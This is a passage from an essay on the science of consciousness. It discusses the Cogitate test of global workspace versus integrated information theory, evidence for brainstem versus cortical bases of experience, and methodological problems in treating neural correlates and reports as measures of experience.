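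Researchers could decode the direction a face was turned from posterior electrodes with about 95 per cent accuracy. They could not decode it from prefrontal electrodes or prefrontal fMRI. Prefrontal MEG gave 35 per cent accuracy, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and the difference may have come from signal leaking from further back. Adding prefrontal data to posterior data never improved decoding with electrodes or MEG. These results matched integrated information theory's prediction, though its proponents had not counted that prediction as critical. Global workspace theory's prediction held for category but not for direction.

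The most damaging result for global workspace theory came from the second question. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one at the start and one at the end. A looser search found one electrode with such a pair, but its responses came earlier than predicted. The method detected the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was capable of finding it.

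Only 25 of 657 electrodes in the posterior cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, but this met the criterion for integrated information theory. Most face-selective electrodes responded only briefly. Information about whether the picture was a face or an object lasted throughout, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although participants presumably still saw its orientation. The MEG data supported neither theory on this question.

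Both theories failed the third test as the researchers had planned it. Linked activity between areas was early, brief and slow, at 2 to 25 cycles per second, and mostly a by-product of each area responding to the picture. The researchers then tried another measure, not specified as the main test, that tracks whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. With this measure, the implanted electrodes showed brief links between specialised visual areas and the prefrontal cortex at the time global workspace theory predicted. Links with early visual cortex were again too brief for integrated information theory. The prefrontal links support global workspace theory, but less strongly than success on the agreed measure would have.

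Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner between integrated information theory and global workspace theory. They considered the absence of lasting posterior synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. For global workspace theory, it was the absence of a response when a picture vanished. On that theory, the workspace should have responded when the screen went blank, because this is an obvious change in experience.

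### How the two camps replied

Supporters of global workspace theory reply in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* that visible pictures set off a brief prefrontal response within the predicted period of 200 to 800 milliseconds, however long the pictures were shown and whether or not they mattered to the task. They also object that an experiment with only visible pictures could not test their main prediction, which is about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

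The objection is fair, but it also weakens the support that workspace theorists claim. Without unseen pictures for comparison, nobody can tell whether the prefrontal response occurred only when people saw the picture or would have followed an unseen one too. The objection also doesn't remove the two failures. If a content has to reach the workspace to be conscious, the direction of a clearly seen face should be there. Workspace theorists could answer that finer recordings would reveal it, since the experiment did not record from single neurons. They could also give up the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts every detail. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that it may broadcast only some contents, such as categories.

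Proponents of integrated information theory say the results support their claim that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness. They attribute the missing synchrony mainly to sparse sampling, since only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They add that the final analysis included electrodes that were active only part of the time, although the agreed plan required sustained activity. Small eye movements might also have shifted the picture to different cells in early visual cortex after the first half-second.

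The shortage of electrodes leaves the third prediction closer to untested than refuted. But the positive claim goes too far. Every participant had a working prefrontal cortex, so the experiment could not show that the posterior cortex would have been enough without it. The successes of integrated information theory also do not distinguish it from recurrent processing theory, which places visual experience at the back of the brain too. Nobody measured phi, the central quantity in integrated information theory. The experiment tested where each theory's supporters think its mechanism lies in the human brain, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that either group could change that location and keep its theory.

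Before the paper appeared, its early results helped settle a bet between Koch and Chalmers. In 1998 Koch had wagered a crate of wine that researchers would identify a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023. Nautilus reports that the Cogitate results supported his concession. Both men are among the paper's authors.

### Where agreement ends

Researchers on both sides now accept that posterior areas carry detailed information about what a person sees, that reporting adds frontal activity, and that the P3b is not a general sign of consciousness. They still disagree about whether the posterior activity is enough for visual experience or the prefrontal cortex must also take it up, and therefore about whether the experience begins at around 200 milliseconds or later. Mudrik and colleagues describe a field divided between sensory and cognitive theories,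 each with supporting data. Cleeremans and colleagues write of an "uneasy stasis" and cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two Cogitate theories further in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from many single neurons.

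Biyu He argues that researchers have wrongly assumed that every experience has the same neural correlate, with a fixed place and time. If that assumption is wrong, more data may not be enough to settle the dispute. Even within vision, both the place and the time vary. People shown a degraded black-and-white picture often see only blotches until they have seen the original photograph. They then recognise the degraded version, but take about 800 milliseconds to respond, compared with about 300 for a clear picture. This recognition involves signals passing back and forth across much of the brain for 300 to 500 milliseconds. In another experiment, the brain response that accompanied seeing a noisy letter came at about 200 milliseconds instead of 300 when people had just seen a clear version of the letter. On this view, the two camps may both be right about different stimuli. The correlates of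 emotions, memories and intentions would probably differ even more.

*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* adds some support from EEG. Negative waves over the back of the head differed depending on whether people consciously perceived simple features or higher-level content.

The variation may belong to the processes that lead up to an experience. A hard picture takes longer to work out than an easy one, and the brain may use different areas to do it, but the final step could be the same. Biyu He allows that standard analyses may have missed a constant signature. If there is none, the feature that Fink hoped all correlates of a given experience would share would have to be more abstract than a place or a time. Any test for other species that relied on activity in one human area, or on one wave at 200 milliseconds, would have little evidence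 to support it.

The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, who both worked on the Cogitate study, suspect that the impasse comes from a different assumption. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), they question the common belief that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations and suggest that experience may instead be uneven.

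This bears on the second Cogitate test. Both camps assumed that a person who looks at a face for a second and a half experiences it the whole time, and disagreed only about how the brain keeps the experience going. If people experience the face only intermittently, sustained activity is the wrong thing to look for, and its absence counts against neither theory. This is hard to find out, because people who say they saw the face the whole time are relying on memory, and asking them more often would change how they attend to it. The awareness negativity that lasted as long as its stimulus is a small piece of evidence that experience is continuous, provided that the wave follows experience and not attention.

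## Does human consciousness depend on the cortex at all?

The rival camps in the Cogitate experiment disagreed about which part of the cortex matters most. A smaller group of researchers think the basis of consciousness lies below the cortex, in the upper brainstem. This is the top of the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. It includes the midbrain and evolved long before the cortex.

For other animals, this dispute matters more than the one between the front and back of the cortex. Fish and insects have no cerebral cortex, so if experience always requires one, a hooked trout feels nothing. But all vertebrates have a midbrain with a similar structure. If a midbrain is enough for basic consciousness, then virtually all vertebrates have basic consciousness, as Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* points out. The dispute also affects what we conclude about fetuses. *When does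 consciousness arise* (2026), a review that favours the brainstem, raises the possibility that they have a primitive form of feeling in the third trimester, well before the cortex matures.

### Surgery on waking patients

In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper treated severe epilepsy by removing parts of the cortex. They used only local anaesthetic, so their patients could talk to them during surgery. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, recounts that their 1954 book drew on 750 such operations. Patients stayed continuously conscious while the surgeons removed large areas of cortex. Removing a whole hemisphere deprived patients of some abilities and some kinds of information, but not of consciousness. According to *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, however, restricted damage to the upper brainstem destroyed consciousness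 rapidly and totally.

Penfield and Jasper found another clue in absence seizures. A person having one stares blankly for a few seconds, then carries on where they left off, often unaware that anything happened. The abnormal rhythm begins in both hemispheres at the same instant. When the surgeons stimulated the cortex to map it, they accidentally set off every other kind of seizure, but never the complete electrical pattern of an absence. Jasper and a colleague had produced that pattern in cats by stimulating the middle of the thalamus. Penfield and Jasper inferred that a central system in the upper brainstem, connected equally to both hemispheres, supplies the key mechanism of consciousness.

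They did not think this system could work without the cortex, and their operations could not have shown that it could, because a patient who has lost one hemisphere still has the other. Merker acknowledges that adults with massive damage to both hemispheres usually enter a vegetative state, but he argues that such damage also disrupts the many brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex.

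### Merker's argument

Merker goes further than Penfield and Jasper. He argues that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness by itself, and that the cortex supplies more elaborate contents.

Merker's argument starts from what consciousness might be for. A moving animal must keep matching what it needs with what is around it and what it can do. On his account, the upper brainstem combines these three kinds of information and selects the next act. We usually breathe without noticing, for example, but when we have to clear a blocked airway or escape from a pit full of carbon dioxide, a powerful feeling of suffocation enters consciousness. Merker holds that consciousness depends on this arrangement of circuits, whatever the size of the brain. His account explains why combining the information would be useful, but a machine might combine it too, and the account does not explain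 why doing so should feel like anything.

Merker derives the testable prediction that the superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain that helps turn the eyes and head towards things, should be involved whenever one conscious content replaces another. He cites a brain-imaging study of an illusion that combines sights and sounds. Participants experienced the illusion on only some of the trials with identical stimuli, and the colliculus was active on those trials. The result fits his prediction, but the activity could be a precursor or a consequence of the experience.

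### Life without a cortex

A more direct test is to see what remains when the cortex is missing. Rats can still climb, swim, groom, play and mate after their cortex is surgically removed. Females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups, though less well than intact rats. Cats that lost theirs in infancy can learn to choose the correct arm of a maze by sight.

Something similar happens naturally in hydranencephaly, in which most of a child's cortex is missing, often because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have routinely classified these children as vegetative. Shewmon and colleagues examined four of them under good conditions in 1999 and judged all four conscious by ordinary neurological criteria.

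Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the families. He saw children aged ten months to five years smile, laugh, fuss and cry in ways that suited the situation. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some made a noise by kicking trinkets hung within reach, or used a switch to start a favourite toy, and looked pleased with the result. Parents also described absence seizures, from which the child would "come back". Merker takes this as weighty evidence, because a child who loses consciousness in a seizure must have been conscious beforehand. But this inference depends on absence seizures interrupting experience in these children, as they do in other people, and an observer can see only that behaviour is interrupted.

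Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, object that Merker recorded impressions of a handful of children without analysing brain scans or testing their senses systematically. Hydranencephaly usually spares some cortex, and the young brain can reorganise itself. Merker answers that the spared cortex does not match the children's abilities. Some visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children generally hear better than they see. Their brainstem hearing pathways are intact, while the stroke often damages the optic nerve. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Gamper described in 1926. She smiled, though an autopsy found no neural tissue above her thalamus.

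These replies make surviving cortex a less likely explanation, but they leave open whether the behaviour involves experience. Key and colleagues recall that the nineteenth-century physiologist Pflüger pulled the paw of a headless frog, watched the animal tuck it away and crouch, and concluded that the frog was afraid. That would mean a spinal cord can feel fear, which hardly anyone now accepts. A child who starts a favourite toy behaves much more flexibly than a headless frog, so there is less reason to doubt that the child has experience. Even so, Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but questions whether wakefulness amounts to phenomenal consciousness.

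The decision to give pain relief requires less certainty, because nobody has evidence good enough to justify refusing it. Merker reports that parents have surprised medical staff by asking for pain relief for a child who was crying during an invasive procedure.

### Waking from anaesthesia

Anaesthesia lets researchers study how a healthy brain loses and regains consciousness. In *Returning from Oblivion*, Langsjo, Alkire and colleagues (2012) mapped blood flow in volunteers' brains as they woke from anaesthetics. They counted volunteers as conscious once they moved in response to a spoken command. At that point, a core of deep regions and limbic regions, which are involved in emotion and motivation, had become active and begun to work with parts of the frontal and parietal cortex.

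Both sides have cited this result. In *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2016), who broadly agree with Merker, emphasise the remark by Langsjo and colleagues that "only minimal cortical activity is necessary" at the moment of waking. Their critic Allen-Hermanson had pointed out that this still makes some cortical activity necessary. Klein and Barron reply that nearly all of that activity was in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres. People with damage to this area on one side do not usually lose consciousness. Those with damage on both sides may stop moving and speaking, but there is substantial evidence that they remain conscious. If so, consciousness does not require this area, but it does not follow that a person could wake with no working cortex at all.

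A bigger problem for both readings is that responsiveness was used as the sign of consciousness. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave 39 men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, then woke them abruptly and asked what they had been experiencing. They also woke 37 men from sleep and asked them the same question. Most had been having experiences while unresponsive, but without awareness of their surroundings. A volunteer who starts obeying commands may therefore be reconnecting with the outside world after a dream, and the activity that Langsjo and colleagues recorded may reflect that reconnection. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* identified the thalamus, the cingulate cortex and the angular gyri, a pair of areas in the parietal cortex, as fundamental to consciousness. But it compared men who were responsive and aware of their surroundings with men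 who were neither, so its findings may also reflect reconnection.

*From molecule to oblivion* (Baron and Devor, 2023) describes a small area of the rat brainstem where a minute injection of certain anaesthetics rapidly causes loss of consciousness. Injections elsewhere do not have this effect, and rats with damage to the area are relatively insensitive to the same drugs given in the ordinary way. This is strong evidence against the standard view that these drugs work by suppressing activity all over the brain. It is much weaker evidence about where experience arises, because pathways from this area act on distant parts of the nervous system. The injection may stop the brainstem from producing experience, or it may stop the brainstem from keeping the cortex active.

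### The argument from pain

In 2026 the same two researchers, Marshall Devor and Mark Baron, set out a broader argument in *The Neuroscientist*. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports their central observation that stimulating people's cortex may make them see light or hear sounds but almost never makes them feel pain. This is puzzling because painful stimuli do activate areas of the cortex. Devor (2007), in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness*, had already noted that neither stimulating those areas nor widespread epileptic activity produces pain, and that damage to the cortex does not abolish it. *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* adds that epileptic seizures rarely begin with a painful sensation. Dolan also mentions a patient who could still feel pain fully despite extensive damage to the areas that researchers most often associate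 with it.

Devor and Baron infer that pain arises below the cortex, probably in the brainstem. They argue that pain differs from sight in how much computation it needs. Seeing a face takes a great deal, for which a cortex is useful, but the simple message of pain, fight or flee, is available as soon as the signal reaches its first relay in the central nervous system. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) proposes that raw consciousness began with pain, and that the cortex much later began sending its results to this older circuitry.

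However, an electrode activates only a small patch of tissue. Starr (2026) notes in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* that pain has no dedicated area in the cortex. If pain depends on a pattern of activity across several areas, stimulating any one of them might not cause pain, and losing one might leave enough of the pattern intact for pain to persist. Sgourdou (2022) defends a view of this kind in *The Consciousness of Pain*, arguing that pain depends on interaction between the thalamus and cortex. The rarity of painful seizures is harder to explain this way because seizures can spread widely, although their activity may be too disorderly to reproduce the right pattern.

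The conclusion also extends beyond pain. Dolan writes that Devor and Baron use "phenomenal consciousness" for the underlying feeling of existing as an observer, which remains when a person shuts out sights and sounds. They class particular sights, sounds and memories as access consciousness. Block, by contrast, would count the look of a red apple as phenomenal too. Pain is a particular experience, so even if the brainstem produces it, the feeling of existing as an observer and the look of the apple could depend on other structures.

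### What people lose with their cortex

Damage to the cortex can remove one kind of experience and leave the rest. People with injuries to the primary visual cortex go blind in the corresponding part of their visual field, and injuries to certain later visual areas can take away the experience of colour. Key and colleagues note that removing the superior colliculus, by contrast, has only modest effects on vision in rodents and primates. They argue that its removal would cause blindness if visual consciousness depended on it. Merker could answer that his system is wider than the colliculus. But he also expects damage to another central part of the system, the zona incerta, to cause no conspicuous deficits, only poorer decisions, which makes his proposal difficult to refute with evidence from brain damage.

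Some people who are blind from damage to the primary visual cortex have an ability called blindsight. They say they see nothing in the blind area, but when urged to guess, they can often point to a light there or tell which way it is moving. Signals from the eyes also reach the midbrain directly, and this route probably contributes to the ability.

Blindsight weakens the evidence that animals without a cortex are conscious. It suggests that deep brain structures can guide accurate responses to things a person does not consciously see. A cat without a cortex that chooses the right arm of a maze may be doing the same. However, people with blindsight can still hear the experimenter and feel the chair, so they have lost some of the contents of consciousness but are still conscious.

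Klein and Barron rely on this difference. They hold that the upper brainstem provides the capacity for experience while the cortex helps determine its contents. They take no position on whether deep structures alone can produce a visual experience in humans. They add that some patients report a vague sense that something happened in the blind area, and researchers disagree about whether these patients are distinct from those who report no awareness. If a faint experience remains, blindsight is a poor example of vision without consciousness.

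### Telling a switch from a basis

Most researchers accept that the brainstem is necessary for consciousness but regard it as an enabling condition, like the brain's blood supply. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes Merker's proposal as a distinctly minority view that the evidence does not definitively exclude. Koch, quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, calls the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers" and not "content-providers". Merker could accept that they are not content-providers, since he thinks the cortex supplies most of the contents of human consciousness, but he disputes that "enablers" covers everything the brainstem does.

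The main findings have an explanation on either view:

| Finding | If the cortex is the basis | If the upper brainstem is the basis |
|---|---|---|
| A small brainstem injury abolishes consciousness | The cortex has lost the input that keeps it working | The basis itself has stopped working |
| Massive damage to both hemispheres leads to a vegetative state | The basis is gone | The damage has disrupted brainstem circuits that depend on cortical input |
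| Damage to visual cortex causes blindness | The tissue that produced visual experience is gone | Visual information no longer reaches the brainstem in a usable form |
| Stimulating visual cortex makes a person see flashes | The cortex produces the flashes | The cortex sends a signal that the brainstem turns into an experience |
| Stimulating the cortex almost never causes pain | Pain needs a pattern that one electrode cannot create | Pain arises below the cortex |

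A lesion can show that a brain needs a structure for consciousness, but not whether that structure is the basis of consciousness or an enabling condition. The need may also be temporary. Key and colleagues describe monkeys that went blind immediately after researchers removed large areas of cortex but left the visual cortex intact. Within months, the monkeys began to respond to visual stimuli again. Only a larger lesion that included part of the frontal lobe caused permanent blindness. A researcher who tested the monkeys with the smaller lesion for only a week might have concluded that vision depended on the missing tissue.

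Stimulation shows that activity in one place can lead to an experience, but not where the experience arises. For example, pressing on a closed eye makes a person see light, but few people conclude from this that the experience arises in the eye.

To separate the two views, researchers would need to study someone in whom one structure works without the other and who can report whether they have any experience. Children with hydranencephaly come closest, but they cannot speak. The argument therefore depends on the rule used to infer experience from behaviour, and Chalmers pointed out that no experiment can test that rule.

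Human consciousness may have its basis in both the cortex and the structures beneath it. Penfield and Jasper thought that consciousness requires the brainstem and cortex to work together. Cottier (2026), in *Have we been looking for consciousness in the wrong place?*, reports near-universal agreement among neuroscientists that consciousness in healthy humans depends on continuous signalling between the cortex and subcortical structures. If this signalling is itself the basis of consciousness, the smallest sufficient system in a human includes parts of both, and neither merely turns consciousness on or off.

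### Losing a cortex and never having one

Klein and Barron argue that proving humans cannot be conscious without a cortex would not settle whether fish can be conscious, because an animal that has lost its cortex is different from one that never had one. Similarly, an office that moved its records from paper to a computer cannot read them when the computer fails, but an office that never bought a computer can carry on with its paper files.

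According to Klein and Barron, Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt propose that older structures supported consciousness in early vertebrates and that the cortex took over key functions after it evolved. On this hypothesis, mammals such as humans came to depend on the cortex, while animals without one kept the older arrangement. Cases of adults who become vegetative after massive cortical damage would then be evidence of how humans depend on the cortex, but would reveal little about fish. Devor and Baron imagine a different history, in which the older circuitry kept producing experience and the cortex only sent it better information.

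The takeover hypothesis could explain why rats cope so well without a cortex when human adults do not, if the cortex takes over less in rats. Children with hydranencephaly might fall in between, since many lost their cortex before birth and their brainstems never came to rely on a mature one. But the same facts fit the view that only the cortex produces experience, if rats need it less for behaviour and feel nothing once it is gone. The hypothesis also removes only one argument that fish are not conscious, and gives no positive reason to think that they are.

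Klein and Barron suggest testing this by comparing what the cortex and deeper structures do across a wide range of vertebrates. Key and colleagues are convinced that humans need a cortex to be conscious, but they also deny that consciousness must depend on the same brain region in every animal. They look for the computations that the cortex carries out, and require networks that predict the brain's own sensory processing. Klein and Barron extend their argument to insects, and look instead for a single model that combines information about an animal's surroundings, bodily needs and movements.

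## Does a correlate measure experience or only accompany it?

At every scale, from the brainstem down to small groups of neurons, it is hard to tell the basis of an experience from what the experience merely depends on. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, calls this basis the neural constitution, meaning the activity that the experience consists in. He argues that researchers really want to find this constitution, and that it may differ from the minimal sufficient correlate in Chalmers's definition.

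### Taking the tower apart

Miller imagines a technique for switching any group of neurons off and on again without harm. Optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen cells respond to light, already does something like this in mice. Researchers would first map all the activity that closely tracks an experience, such as seeing the face in binocular rivalry. They would then silence one group of neurons after another until the experience disappeared. Miller compares this to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower until it falls. The blocks left just before the fall represent the minimal sufficient correlate.

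That minimal set could include neurons that aren't part of the basis, because silencing neurons that only send signals to the basis could also make the experience disappear. It could also leave out neurons that are part of the basis. Suppose an experience consists in the activity of a million neurons, any 900,000 of which would be enough. Researchers could silence any 100,000 of them without any effect and wrongly conclude that those neurons had no part in the experience. Miller considers this kind of redundancy highly probable, at least within a single brain area.

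Stimulation does not settle the matter either, because the stimulated neurons may only activate the basis further along. Researchers can sometimes rule a group of neurons out because it fires too early or too late, or because they know it does something else. Where they cannot, the results would look like this:

| What researchers do to the neurons | Essential part of the basis | Spare part of the basis | Necessary cause | Effect |
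|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record from them | Activity tracks the experience | Activity tracks the experience | Activity tracks the experience | Activity tracks the experience |
| Silence them | Experience stops | Experience continues | Experience stops | Experience continues |
| Stimulate them in a working brain | Experience may occur | Experience may occur | Experience may occur | Experience may occur, through feedback |
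| Stimulate them with all other correlates silenced | Experience may occur | Experience may occur | No experience | No experience |

Only the last experiment separates the basis from its causes and effects. Miller thinks it would give the best possible evidence that some neurons belong to the basis, but it would not find all of them, because adding spare neurons once the experience had appeared would change nothing. Two different groups of neurons might also each produce the experience alone, a small-scale case of multiple realisation, in which different physical structures produce the same mental state. The experiment could miss the basis entirely if its neurons work properly only while connected to other active areas. People also cannot report an experience unless signals reach the areas for memory and speech, so researchers would have to leave some of its effects in place.

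The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Miller that spare neurons make no real difference, since silencing them leaves the experience unchanged. Miller replies that scientists would still want to know why the redundancy exists and how much tissue an experience needs. Proponents of integrated information theory would deny that any neurons are spare. On their theory, even inactive neurons help determine an experience, so removing any of them from its basis must change the experience slightly. Hohwy's point is fair for spare neurons, but it does not address causes. Mistaking a cause of experience for its basis would matter a great deal in an animal that had only one of the two.

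### From correlates to difference makers

Mallatt (2021), in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, answers critics of the search for correlates with a three-step method from the philosopher John Searle:

1. Find a neural correlate of consciousness.
2. Test whether it is a cause. Producing it should make an unconscious subject conscious, and shutting it down should make a conscious subject unconscious.
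3. Develop a theory of why this cause has this effect.

Mallatt regards this as the usual way scientists get from a correlation to a mechanism. The second step improves on recording, because a mere effect of consciousness would fail the shutdown test. But an earlier cause could pass both tests. The small area of rat brainstem that Baron and Devor describe passes the shutdown test, yet it may only keep the cortex active.

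Whether a correlate measures experience therefore depends mostly on the third step, a theory of consciousness. Cutting the fuel line stops a car, but people who understand engines know that the fuel line doesn't turn the wheels. A good theory of consciousness would similarly explain which parts of the brain do what. Searle admits that researchers are a long way from having one, and they may find it hard to agree on one. Michel (2019), in *Consciousness Science Underdetermined*, shows that nineteenth-century scientists already disagreed about the physical basis of consciousness and about whether people experience more than they can report. He suggests that the evidence has never forced anyone to give up a theory.

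Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, propose that researchers look for difference makers instead of sufficient correlates. A pattern of brain activity is a difference maker for an experience if intervening on the activity would change the experience. Claims about difference makers always involve a contrast. For example, one pattern rather than another might make a person see a young face rather than an old one.

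Klein and colleagues point out that contrastive experiments have never shown that activity in a brain area is sufficient for an experience. Comparing brain activity when people see a face with activity when they see a house points to the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. But this shows only that the area makes a difference to what someone experiences when they are awake and the rest of their brain is intact.

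Their model is genetics. Geneticists who name a fruit-fly gene after an eye colour mean that changing the gene changes the colour in an otherwise normal fly, not that the gene could grow an eye by itself. Cataloguing such differences can lead to a mechanism. For example, one human mutation causes respiratory infections, infertility and, in half of cases, a heart on the right side of the body. These effects occur together because the mutation affects cilia, tiny hair-like structures involved in all three.

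Difference makers also allow for interactions that researchers looking for correlates tend to overlook. Klein and colleagues compare the usual assumption, that each brain state contributes to experience independently, to a toy light board in which each peg shows its own colour whatever the other pegs do. Experiences may not combine so simply. Someone might feel a suffocating paranoia only if they believed the police were at the door and had also taken marijuana. Neither brain state alone would be enough for the feeling, but changing either would change it.

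One objection is that this makes the search too easy, since a well-lit banana is a difference maker for seeing yellow. Klein and colleagues agree that the banana is a difference maker, but say that some difference makers are more informative than others. Many changes to a banana don't affect its apparent colour, whereas changing activity in a colour area of the cortex should change the colour a person sees even if everything else stays the same.

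"Difference makers" is a more accurate description of what most experiments find. It does not close Miller's gap, because both causes and parts of the basis make a difference, and Klein and colleagues prefer to include both. They leave the explanation of why each difference holds to a later theory. Geneticists could build such a theory because anyone can see the colour of a fly's eyes, but researchers who want to catalogue differences in experience first need a reliable way to tell that an experience has changed.

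### Thermometers and reports

Researchers usually find out what people experience by asking them. In *Insect Consciousness*, Overgaard (2021) argues that indirect measures, such as eye movements or brain waves, share the weaknesses of these reports. Researchers first have to match the measure to what people say, so if people misremember, or describe a faint glimpse as "unseen", the measure will be wrong in the same way.

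A measure can also be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel criticizes the Perceptual Awareness Scale on these grounds. The scale's four steps are no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. Its designers asked participants to invent their own categories for describing simple shapes, and almost all the participants arrived at these four. Researchers often treat a higher rating as a higher degree of consciousness, but Michel objects that it may only reflect how clear the image is. For example, a person looking at a tree through fog may be fully conscious of a blurred tree.

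How researchers interpret the rating scale affects which correlate they accept. In one MEG study that Michel discusses, early activity at the back of the brain predicted people's ratings and later prefrontal activity did not, so the researchers concluded that the early activity was the more likely correlate of consciousness. If the scale measures clarity, however, the early activity may only show the brain forming a clear or blurred image that becomes conscious later. Michel offers the P3 wave as a possible sign of that later moment. No-report experiments count against the P3b, but another late process could mark that moment instead. People who give higher ratings also do better at identifying what they saw, but this does not validate the scale, because a clearer image would both raise ratings and make identification easier.

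The first people to use thermometers had a similar problem, which philosophers of science call the problem of coordination. They could not check that a column of liquid measured temperature without already having a way to measure temperature. According to Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, they began by comparing early instruments with how hot or cold things felt, and found that the two usually agreed. They also knew that touch could mislead, because the same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in warm water and hot to one that has just been in cold water, and it cannot be both. The instruments gave consistent readings in such cases, so they were at least as good as touch, and better where touch was unreliable. Later experimenters improved them by comparing thermometers made with different liquids, gases or kinds of glass.

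Michel thinks consciousness researchers can proceed in the same way. They have two imperfect measures, how well people can tell stimuli apart and what people say about their own perception. He supports each with a principle that is usually true:

- The better someone sees a thing, the more likely they are to be conscious of it.
- People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

When a large picture of a squirrel stays on a screen for three seconds, people's performance and their reports both indicate that they see it. The two measures conflict in blindsight, where people perform well but say they see nothing. Michel accepts the patients' reports, because the patients could probably tell if they were having a visual experience. A method that matches performance in ordinary cases and the patients' reports in blindsight is therefore a better measure of experience than performance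 alone.

Researchers can also correct a measure by modelling its faults. In an experiment that Michel describes, Fleming and Dolan briefly showed people strings of letters, each followed by a mask, and asked whether the letters formed a word. Participants bet either 5 pounds or 50 pence on their answer. A high bet might indicate that they had seen the letters, but people who hate losing money might bet low even when they had. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal gambler and a loss-averse gambler would bet, and the participants' bets closely followed the loss-averse pattern. Other researchers later developed versions of the test in which nobody could lose money.

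This is a good answer to part of Overgaard's objection. A measure calibrated against report need not inherit all of report's errors. But nobody has found a counterpart to the lukewarm water, a case that plainly shows a careful report of present experience to be wrong. In blindsight, Michel's second principle treats report as decisive. The betting model corrects for people's attitude to money, but it still assumes that confidence in an answer indicates experience. Mckilliam is less hopeful than Michel, and argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that our limited access to consciousness creates serious difficulties for testing theories and for refining measures step by step. Michel's method should make measures more accurate when people can report what they experience, but it helps much less in deciding whether they also have experiences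 they cannot report.

### Letting the brain overrule the report

Researchers would depend less on report if they could read an experience from the neural activity itself. Chalmers requires a content correlate to represent what the person experiences, which makes this seem possible. In *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?* (2004), the philosophers Alva Noë and Evan Thompson deny that the content of the neural activity matches the content of the experience. A cell in the visual cortex may respond to a vertical line in one small part of the visual field. A person sees the line against a background, from a particular position, as part of a scene they can explore. The cell's response has no such content, even if it occurs every time the person sees the line.

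This argument is convincing for single cells but less so for large populations. Klein and colleagues, who consider their own criticisms similar to Noë and Thompson's, describe how one population might represent a whole face. One change in its activity could make the face look older, and another could make it look friendlier. Differences between activity patterns would then correspond to differences between experiences. A defender of correlates could also drop the requirement that neural and experienced content match, since Chalmers's basic definition requires only that neural states map onto conscious ones. But researchers would then need reports to learn which state goes with which experience. Hesse and Tsao could decode an image that the monkey apparently did not see, so even a good match would not show that the content was conscious.

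In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), the neuroscientist Victor Lamme wants to give neural evidence much more authority. He starts with patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. When an object appears on the left, the signal goes to the right hemisphere, which cannot produce speech, and the patient reports seeing nothing. Yet many of these patients can draw the object with their left hand. Whether they count as having seen it depends on whether researchers trust the words or the drawing, and researchers cannot tell from the behaviour alone which to trust.

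Lamme's main example is an experiment on inattention. People watched a stream of black and white letters and reported any white vowels, while squares sometimes appeared in the textured background. Afterwards, half of the participants said they had not seen the squares, but brain recordings showed that the squares had still set off recurrent signals between visual areas. These participants may never have experienced the squares, or may have experienced them and forgotten.

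Workspace theorists call such states "preconscious" and doubt that science can establish whether they involve experience. Lamme argues that it can, if neural evidence counts equally with behaviour. Stimuli hidden by a mask can activate frontal areas even when people don't see them, so he doubts that frontal activity is the crucial ingredient. Recurrent signals make connected neurons fire together, which triggers the changes in connections that underlie learning. He suggests defining consciousness as recurrent processing. Under that definition, the participants would have been conscious of the squares, whatever they said afterwards.

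Lamme would still accept people's reports in blindsight and when a mask completely hides a stimulus. He wants neural evidence to decide the disputed cases in between, and he offers his own definition as an example of this approach, though he accepts that the definition may turn out to be wrong. If it is right, researchers could look for consciousness in coma patients and animals without relying on behaviour. One prediction of the definition is that people will learn about the colours they experience rather than the physical wavelengths of the light, even when they cannot report what they have learned.

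Lamme compares this change in definition to classifying dolphins as mammals despite their appearance. But biologists can examine the features dolphins share with other mammals, whereas nobody can examine the forgotten experience of a square. Lamme settles whether the participants were conscious by changing what "conscious" means, and a workspace theorist could reach the opposite conclusion from the same recordings by defining consciousness as global broadcast. The evidence for recurrence also comes largely from experiments in which people reported what they saw, so Lamme would be using reports to establish a measure and then using that measure to overrule reports.

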